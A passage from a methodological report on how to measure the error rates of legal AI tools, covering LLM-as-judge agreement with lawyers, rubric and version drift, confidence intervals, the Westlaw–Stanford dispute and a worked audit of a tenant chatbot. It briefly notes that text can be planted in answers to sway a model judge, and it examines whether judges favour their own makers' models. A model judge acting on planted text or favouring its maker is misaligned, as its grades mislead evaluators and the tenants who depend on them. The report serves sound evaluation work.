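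A fairer method is to leave out one lawyer at a time and compare both that lawyer and the model grader with the remaining lawyers. Nagl notes that *LEXam* used this kind of test. Its grader passed, though the three experts agreed only moderately with one another.

A low error rate on single criteria could lead to a high error rate on whole answers. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the majority on 12.6% of criteria. If these disagreements were independent, it would agree with the majority on all nine criteria for only 30% of answers. It marked as failed about 10% of the criteria that the majority passed, so under the same assumption, an answer that deserved to pass all nine would have a 37% chance of doing so.

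In the actual results, the judge and the majority agreed on whether the whole answer should pass for 39 of the 45 answers (86.7%). Pairs of lawyers agreed 87.9% of the time. One reason the judge's agreement was this high is that a wrong verdict on one criterion often doesn't change the result. An answer that misses three criteria still fails if the judge overlooks one of them. The judge's mistakes probably also cluster in a few difficult answers. The sample may also have been slightly easier than the full test, since it had about 7.6 criteria per answer instead of 9.4.

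Drozdov and colleagues also argue that the judges did not favour models from their own companies, because each judge agreed least with the lawyers when grading those models. But low agreement does not show whether a judge was too lenient or too harsh. A judge that wrongly passed many answers from its own company's models would also disagree with the lawyers often. To rule out favouritism, an evaluator would need to compare the wrong passes and wrong fails for each company's models.

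### Ranking models and grading single answers

A language model used as a grader can rank models well and still be unreliable on single answers. In *LEGALSCOPE*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to grade 28 models and model settings on law exam questions with reference answers, and on questions based on real Chinese judgments that asked the model to argue for or against the court's treatment of an issue. People graded a sample of both kinds, and the table shows how closely GPT-5.5's scores correlated with theirs.

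| Type of question | Each model's average score | Single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exams (80 questions, 2,240 answers) | 0.948 | 0.910 |
| Real cases (10 questions, 280 answers) | 0.703 | 0.312 |

On exams, the judge did well both at telling good models from bad ones and at scoring single answers. On real cases, it could still tell good models from bad ones to some extent, but its score for a single answer was a poor predictor of the lawyers' score. Averaging a model's scores hides many of these mistakes, because the judge may be too generous to one answer and too harsh on another. Part of the disagreement comes from the lawyers, because the two who graded the real cases did not fully agree with each other. Their weighted kappa was between 0.56 and 0.68, depending on the criterion. The real-case figures are also imprecise because they come from only ten questions.

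This distinction matters to a legal-aid group that wants to use a language model judge to decide which answers to show to tenants. A correlation of 0.948 across models would be of little use to the group, because it needs to know whether each answer is right. The correlation would be more useful to someone who only wants to choose between models.

Even a reliable ranking of models does not give a reliable error rate. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 expert-written criteria. Its main judge was Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. On a sample of 50 questions, this judge ordered pairs of models the same way legal experts did 90% of the time on average. Three other judges, applied to the full test, agreed with it on about 99% of pairs, but that figure is inflated by four models so weak that any judge would have put them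 last.

The scores depended heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 ranked thirteenth with all four judges, but it earned 59.5% of the available points with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and 46.6% with Kimi K2.6. Nagl reports a kappa of only 0.59 between the main judge and the experts on individual criteria.

The wording of the rubric can have an even larger effect. Han and colleagues tried three versions of their real-case rubric on the same 200 answers. The average scores were 76.8, 56.3 and 71.3 out of 100, while a lawyer's average was 75.5. They rejected the first version because high marks were too easy to get and strong models scored close to the maximum. They adopted the third, although the first had come closer to the lawyer's average. Matching a lawyer's average is therefore not enough to make a rubric good, but readers should know that the final scores depend on which version was chosen.

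### Drift, long answers and shared blind spots

A judge can change during an evaluation. Han and colleagues called their judge by the general name "gpt-5.5" rather than a dated version, so an update could have changed the grading partway through. In a study that Nagl cites, updates shifted how strictly judges graded by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A newer model can also be a worse judge. In public law, with the same rubric and solution, agreement with the human grades was 0.91 for GPT-5 but 0.36 for GPT-5.1.

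The same version of a model can also grade the same answer differently on a second run. Al Zubaer and colleagues ran every judge three times. With both documents, GPT-5's agreement in public law had a standard deviation of only 0.016 across the runs, compared with 0.19 for a DeepSeek model with only the rubric.

Model judges often favour long answers. The bias is hard to detect from scores alone, because better models may also write more. In *Legal Research Bench*, models that wrote longer answers tended to pass more often (rank correlation of about 0.7). Drozdov and colleagues think this reflects the models' ability, and note that GPT-5.5 came second with answers of only about 990 words. They may be right, but an evaluator can test for the bias directly by adding true but useless sentences to an answer and checking whether its grade rises. The fire-safety judge had the opposite bias, so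 evaluators should not assume that every judge rewards length.

The hardest mistakes to find are those the judge shares with the models it grades. If Westmark changed its deadline after the judge and the models had finished training, a judge without an up-to-date answer key would pass an answer that gave the old deadline. Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Al Zubaer and colleagues took the median grade from three large open models, agreement with the human grades in public law rose to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the best of the three. But none of the 26 judges in the Thai study reproduced the minority reading of the regulation, so a panel of them would have missed it too. Benchmarks that report only how well judges agree with one another therefore leave out the most important comparison, which is with human grades.

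People can also manipulate judges by adding text to an answer that is meant to influence its grade.

### Checks before trusting a judge

Before a language model grades real answers, Nagl recommends testing it on altered copies of an answer whose correct grade is known. In the tenant example, the evaluator could start with an answer that gives the 30-day deadline, explains the exception and cites section 12.

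| Change to the answer | What the judge should do |
|---|---|
| Replace it with a copy of the question | Fail every criterion |
| Reword it without changing its meaning | Give the same grade |
| Add ten true sentences about smoke alarms | Give the same grade |
| Remove the forwarding-address exception | Fail only that criterion |
| Cite section 21 instead of section 12 | Fail only the citation |
| Follow the other court on email addresses, with good reasons | Give the same grade |
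| Say 60 days and calculate the due date correctly from that | Count one error, not two |

A judge that passes these tests can still be wrong about real answers, so the evaluator should also take the following steps:

1. Fix the version of the judge, its instructions and the rubric, and record all three. Software should add up the points, because models make arithmetic mistakes.
2. Require the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion, and have software check that the quotation is in the answer. This catches invented passages, but a person still has to check whether a real passage means what the judge thinks it means.
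3. Grade a sample several times with the same judge, and once with a judge from another company. Large differences are a reason not to trust either.
4. Have lawyers grade a random sample without seeing the judge's grades. It should include every model and every main type of question, with enough wrong answers to estimate the judge's sensitivity.
5. Count wrong passes and wrong fails separately for each model. If the judge is much stricter with one model than with another, a single correction for both will distort the comparison.
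6. Keep some questions aside for the final check. If the evaluator adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the lawyers on certain questions, its agreement on those questions will overstate how well it does on new ones.
7. Send an answer to a lawyer when the judge's runs disagree or when the answer takes a route the rubric does not cover. The lawyer should also see some answers the judge graded confidently, since it can be confidently wrong. This may leave people with much of the work. In one calculus exam that Nagl mentions, they had to grade about 70% of the items to reach human accuracy.
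8. Repeat the comparison with lawyers whenever the judge, the tested models or the type of question changes.

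## Turning grades into a reliability figure

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that 42% of the answers they tested from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research were accurate. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, replied that its own tests showed an accuracy rate of "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". Both had lawyers or legal experts grade the answers. But a reliability figure is a prediction about answers nobody has graded, so it also depends on which questions the testers asked, how many they asked, and whether the tool would give the same answer twice.

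### The dispute over Westlaw

In the company's reply, Westlaw's Mike Dahn said that it had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions before and after release. Two lawyers graded each result, and a more senior lawyer resolved disagreements. This is more thorough than the Stanford procedure, in which one person graded each answer and another checked a sample. Dahn suggested that the Stanford rates were higher partly because the researchers asked types of questions that the company rarely or never sees.

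The published counts limit how much this can explain. Of the 202 Stanford questions, 22 had a false premise and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. If customers never ask either kind, that leaves 150 questions about general legal research, particular jurisdictions and recent changes in the law. Westlaw gave 85 accurate answers in total, so even if all of them were to these 150 questions, its accuracy on them would be only 57%.

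The definition of an error could explain more. The Stanford figure of 42% doesn't count 51 incomplete answers (refusals or answers without citations) as accurate. If only hallucinated answers count as wrong, accuracy rises to 67%.

| Change to the Stanford results | Westlaw's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Leave out false-premise and factual questions | At most 57% |
| Count only hallucinated answers as wrong | 67% |
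| Both | At most 91% |

The scenario in the last row is unlikely, because Westlaw would have had to hallucinate on all 52 of the questions left out. Magesh and colleagues report that the tools were most accurate on false-premise questions and hallucinated in every category.

A more lenient definition could close the rest of the gap by itself. Under the Stanford rule, one false statement anywhere makes an answer a hallucination, and Westlaw's answers were long, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If the company's lawyers passed an answer whenever its main conclusion was right, they would have passed some answers that the Stanford graders failed. Customers' questions may also be easier than the Stanford questions of the same type.

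Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions, grades or definition of accuracy, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right. Artificial Lawyer compared the two results in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* and promised to send the company more questions. In *There is no free benchmark*, Guha, Zhang and colleagues think different questions may explain the gap, but agree it is impossible to know without the company's test.

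### Question mix and sampling error

Suppose a tool gets 10% of routine questions wrong and 40% of questions where authorities conflict. Its overall error rate is 13% if one question in ten involves a conflict, and 25% if half do. If an evaluator publishes the error rate for each type of question, readers can calculate the overall rate for the mix of questions in their own work.

It is hard to find out what people ask these tools. Guha and colleagues point out that confidentiality can prevent even vendors from seeing how clients use their tools, and that academics usually have no access to that information. Magesh and colleagues wrote many of their own questions and deliberately included difficult areas, such as disagreements between federal appeals courts. They registered the questions publicly before running the tests, so they could not select those that the tools got wrong, but this does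 not make the questions typical.

A vendor can also choose an easy test. Guha and colleagues report that Paxton AI, a legal technology company, announced a score of over 94% on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had overruled another, and simple word-counting programs get nearly all of the examples right.

Even with typical questions, chance affects which ones end up in the test. A 95% confidence interval shows how large that effect could be. Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, use the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples and low error rates. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96, the interval is:

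(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a measured error rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11% to 33% with 50 answers, from 15% to 26% with 200, and from 17% to 23% with 800. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many answers. A tool that makes no errors in 50 answers could still have a true error rate of 7%.

For Westlaw's 85 accurate answers out of 202, the interval is 35% to 49%. If Thomson Reuters used at least 200 questions, its interval would be no wider than 85% to 93%. Chance therefore cannot explain the gap between the two results.

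Comparing two tools on the same questions needs a different calculation, based on the questions that only one tool got wrong. Suppose Tool A gets 40 of 200 questions wrong, Tool B gets 50 wrong, and 35 of those questions are the same. Then A alone failed 5 and B alone failed 15. If the tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. Comparing only the tools' intervals, which overlap, would miss this evidence of a difference. Evaluators should therefore publish the results for each question as well as the totals.

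### Variation between runs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose Tool C has a 20% chance of getting any question wrong on each run, while Tool D always gets the same 20% of questions wrong. Both have an error rate of 20% when an evaluator asks each question once. The results differ when the evaluator asks three times:

| How the evaluator scores three runs | Tool C | Tool D |
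|---|---|---|
| Average of the runs | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong if any run is wrong | 49% | 20% |
| Wrong if most runs are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong only if every run is wrong | 1% | 20% |

The average is the best guide for a tenant who asks once and acts on the answer. A company that counts only the best of three answers could make Tool C look almost perfect, but a tenant wouldn't know which answer was best. The difference between the tools still matters to users, because asking again can reveal a mistake by Tool C but never one by Tool D.

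Asking 200 questions three times also gives less information about a tool's error rate than asking 600 different questions. For Tool D, the extra runs add none. An evaluator who entered 600 answers into the formula above would get an interval that is much too narrow.

Vals AI submitted each question in its October 2025 legal research study at least three times to reduce this variation, but it did not explain in its report how it combined the responses into one score. Scores also depend on the test settings. Guha and colleagues recall that Google once used an unusual prompting method to put its Gemini model ahead of GPT-4 on a general knowledge test. When other researchers ran both models in the same way, GPT-4 did better.

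### Comparing AI products with lawyers

An error rate of 20% is hard to judge without knowing how often lawyers make mistakes on the same questions. The Vals AI study is one of the few to include a human baseline. Six large law firms helped write 200 questions with reference answers. A separate American firm supplied lawyers to answer them within two weeks, using any resources except generative AI. The AI products tested were ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage.

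Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people graded each answer, and Vals AI averaged their scores. The score had three parts:

| Criterion | Points | Weight | What earned full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0–3 | 50% | Correct in substance, with only minor omissions |
| Authoritativeness | 0–3 | 40% | Cites the sources in the reference answer |
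| Appropriateness | 0–2 | 10% | Clear enough to send to a client or colleague |

The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%, but the lawyers did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question. For accuracy, the specialist tools scored 78% to 81% on questions they could answer, and ChatGPT scored 80%. The specialist tools scored about six points higher than ChatGPT on authoritativeness.

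An accuracy score of 80% means that answers averaged 2.4 points out of 3, not that 20% of them were wrong. A grader could reach that average by giving 80% of answers three points and the rest zero, or by giving 40% three points and 60% two. Two points meant a correct conclusion with minor faults, so in the second case no answer would be wrong in substance. The share of wrong answers could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 20%.

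The scoring may also have disadvantaged the lawyers. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has authority over non-profit organisations. The lawyers gave a short answer without explaining the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products wrote more and scored 80% to 100%. On a California question about unlicensed brokers, the lawyers understood that the client meant securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some assumed the question was about real estate. Overall, the lawyers had fewer zero scores, so they may have made fewer complete mistakes despite their lower average.

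Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Vals AI reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, with an average margin of 31 points where the AI did better and 9 points where the lawyers did. Those figures would put the AI about 21 points ahead overall, but the reported lead is 5 to 9 points. Either one of the figures is wrong or Vals AI calculated the margins in a way it does not explain.

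Vendors could withdraw before publication, and the ones that had signed up for legal research in an earlier Vals AI study declined to take part in this one. The results therefore cover only companies that were willing to have them published. Wagner (2025), in *The AI Benchmarking Tightrope*, had already complained about withdrawals from the earlier study. He runs a legal technology company and thinks the industry's benchmarks have had mixed results at best.

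### Comparing AI answers with professors' answers

Salinas and colleagues asked 16 contract-law professors from 14 American law schools to write questions of the kind students ask after class. They chose 40, and each professor answered ten that someone else had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the course's casebook, answered all 40. The professors then compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them and chose the one they would rather give a student.

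The 16 evaluators made 2,918 comparisons, some of them between the two AI systems. When comparing a professor's answer with an AI answer, they preferred the AI answer 75% of the time, and each evaluator chose the AI answer more often than not.

The professors could also flag an answer as so poor that it would harm a student's learning. The average flag rate was 3.5% for AI answers (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 4.6%) and 12.1% for professors' answers (9.0% to 15.1%). The rates for individual professors' answers ranged from 1.0% to 39.8%, so the AI systems did better than the average professor but worse than the best one.

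Salinas and colleagues got these figures by averaging the share of judges who flagged each answer, so the figures are not error rates. A rate of 3.5% could mean that every judge flagged about one answer in 28, or that one judge in ten flagged about a third of the answers. Flagging was also optional, and a professor might flag a legally correct answer because it was confusing or miss a mistake in a clear one.

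The preferences are even weaker evidence of errors, since one answer wins even if both are wrong. Longer answers won more often, although the AI systems did better than their length and style alone would predict. The professors had also tried to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, so the AI systems were compared with a quick reply after class rather than with advice a lawyer had checked. Salinas and colleagues acknowledge that they measured preference rather than accuracy.

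The sample was also small. Only 16 of the 60 invited professors took part, and they came disproportionately from top-ranked schools. Still, the study is good evidence that specialists found short AI answers on basic contract law at least as useful as their colleagues' answers.

### Why counts of court decisions are not an error rate

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

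Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI, so we can't turn this count into a rate. The 2,334 filings would be 2.3% of the total if there were 100,000, but 0.02% if there were ten million.

The count also misses many errors. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a case mainly when a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It omits mistakes that the lawyer corrected before filing, that nobody noticed, or that the judge ignored. Invented cases are easier to notice than real cases that do not support the point, so the database provides little evidence of how common the subtler errors are. It covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to search.

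The trend is just as hard to interpret. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools, which is plausible, but lawyers may also be checking their citations more carefully, and courts may have stopped writing about every incident.

The barrister Matthew Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts more broadly, including suspected and disputed cases. He classified 64% of his 100 entries as involving people without lawyers and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers might use AI more often.

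Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered, while Lee expected the problem to have faded by now and thinks it is still significant. They can both be right. The databases show that the harm is real and what forms it takes, but a low count doesn't justify trusting a particular tool.

### Who should run the tests

Guha and colleagues argue that the shortage of good public figures is mainly an institutional problem. The results of a legal AI test depend on who chooses the tasks, the questions, the way the systems are run, the measurements, the systems to include and how much to publish.

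Vendors have the money and technical skill but gain from choosing easy tasks. Law firms know what lawyers really ask, but a firm that finds the best tool has a reason to hide the result from competitors. Academics are more independent, but they often lack money and access to the products. If they publish all their questions, developers can train on them. Journals have little interest in publishing an old test repeated on new products. Courts, bar associations and government agencies can represent the public but usually lack the expertise.

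The researchers therefore recommend different arrangements for different budgets. With plenty of money, an independent body could run regular tests on private questions, as the American standards agency NIST has done for face recognition since 1994. With about a tenth as much, a consortium could divide the work, with public bodies choosing the tasks, academics designing the tests, and law firms providing money and graders. With even less, grants should fund narrow tests of tools for people who cannot afford a lawyer, because those users are the least able to judge the answers.

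The argument explains the Westlaw dispute well. Thomson Reuters knew more about its customers' questions, while the Stanford researchers had more reason to publish their methods. No vendor seems to have replied directly to the paper, but Dahn had already called for independent testing and proposed a consortium with Stanford in a 2024 statement.

Parts of the paper have become outdated since it was accepted in October 2025. It states that there were no public benchmarks for answering legal research questions, but *Legal Research Bench* has since provided one. It also says little about companies whose business is testing AI, such as Vals AI. These companies have the expertise and can repeat a test whenever a new model appears, but they may depend on the companies they test. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant in its 2025 study was also a customer. Most new public results are for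 general models, so lawyers still know little about the research products they pay for.

### A worked audit

Suppose a legal-aid group in Westmark wants to know whether a chatbot is safe to offer to tenants. It draws 200 questions at random from last year's helpline records, and two housing lawyers write a dated answer key for each question. Before testing, the group decides that a fault is serious if it would change what the tenant does next, and lesser if it only makes the answer harder to check or defend. It ignores trivial slips.

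The group asks each question once. The chatbot refuses to answer 20, and a person confirms that none of these replies contains advice. A model judge grades the other 180 and finds serious faults in 24, lesser faults in 36 and no faults in 120.

The judge may be wrong, so housing lawyers grade a random half of the answers in each of these three categories without seeing the judge's grades.

| Judge's grade | Answers | Lawyers checked | Serious | Lesser | Sound |
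|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 24 | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Lesser | 36 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Sound | 120 | 60 | 4 | 6 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 90 | 17 | 19 | 54 |

Each checked answer represents two answers, so the group estimates that 34 answers have serious faults, 38 have only lesser faults and 108 are sound. The judge had found only 24 serious faults. The lawyers' sample comes from the same test, so the group can scale it up directly without the formula based on sensitivity and specificity.

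This correction works because the judge can usually distinguish good answers from bad ones. The judge in the Polish exam study, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), could not. Grades from such a judge would add almost nothing to the lawyers' sample.

The confidence interval has to allow for two kinds of chance, which questions the group drew and which answers the lawyers checked. For serious faults, the rate p is 34/200, or 0.17. If lawyers had graded everything, the variance would be p(1 − p)/200 = 0.00071. Checking only a share f of each category adds:

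(1/f − 1) × (sum of w × q × (1 − q)) / 200

Here w is the category's share of the 200 questions and q is the share of its checked answers that have a serious fault. Since f is one half, the first factor is 1. The three categories contribute 0.017, 0.025 and 0.037, which add up to 0.079, so the extra variance is 0.079/200 = 0.00040.

The total variance is 0.0011, the same as if lawyers had graded about 128 answers and nobody had used a judge (0.17 × 0.83 / 0.0011). Putting n = 128 into the Wilson formula gives an interval of 11% to 24%. The same method gives the intervals for two other definitions of an error:

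| Definition | Judge alone | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious faults, of all questions | 24/200 = 12% | 34/200 = 17% | 11% to 24% |
| Any fault, of answers given | 60/180 = 33% | 72/180 = 40% | 32% to 49% |
| Any fault or refusal, of all questions | 80/200 = 40% | 92/200 = 46% | 38% to 54% |

A company could advertise this chatbot as 83% reliable, and a critic could report that it fails almost half the time. The group should give most weight to the 17% rate of serious faults, because those are the faults that would harm a tenant. If the group had decided beforehand to accept no more than 10%, it should not offer the chatbot, since the whole interval is above that limit. If the limit had been 20%, the result would be inconclusive.

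Having lawyers grade the other 90 answers would narrow the interval only slightly, to about 12–23%, because most of the uncertainty comes from asking just 200 questions.

The group also asks 40 of the questions a second time, and lawyers grade both answers to each. For four questions, only one of the two answers has a serious fault. If every question had the same 17% chance of a serious fault on each run, this would have happened for about 11 of the 40. The chatbot therefore tends to fail on the same questions, so telling tenants to ask twice would catch few of its mistakes.

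The interval does not allow for mistakes by the lawyers or for a later update to the chatbot. It also applies only to questions like those on the helpline. Tenants who go straight to a chatbot may leave out facts that a helpline worker would have asked for.

### What a published error rate must disclose

Anyone who publishes an error rate for legal answers should also publish:

1. **The system:** its version, the test dates, its settings, what it could search, and how many times it answered each question.
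2. **The questions:** where they came from, how many there were of each type, and the results for each type.
3. **The definition of an error:** which faults count, whether the rate is per claim or per answer, the pass mark, and how refusals affect it.
4. **The answer key:** who wrote it, and the place and date of the law it states.
5. **The grading:** who or what graded the answers, whether they knew which system wrote them, how often graders agreed, and any correction for a model judge's mistakes.
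6. **The numbers:** the counts behind every percentage, with a confidence interval.
7. **The interests involved:** who paid for the test, and whether any vendor saw the questions beforehand or could withdraw its results.
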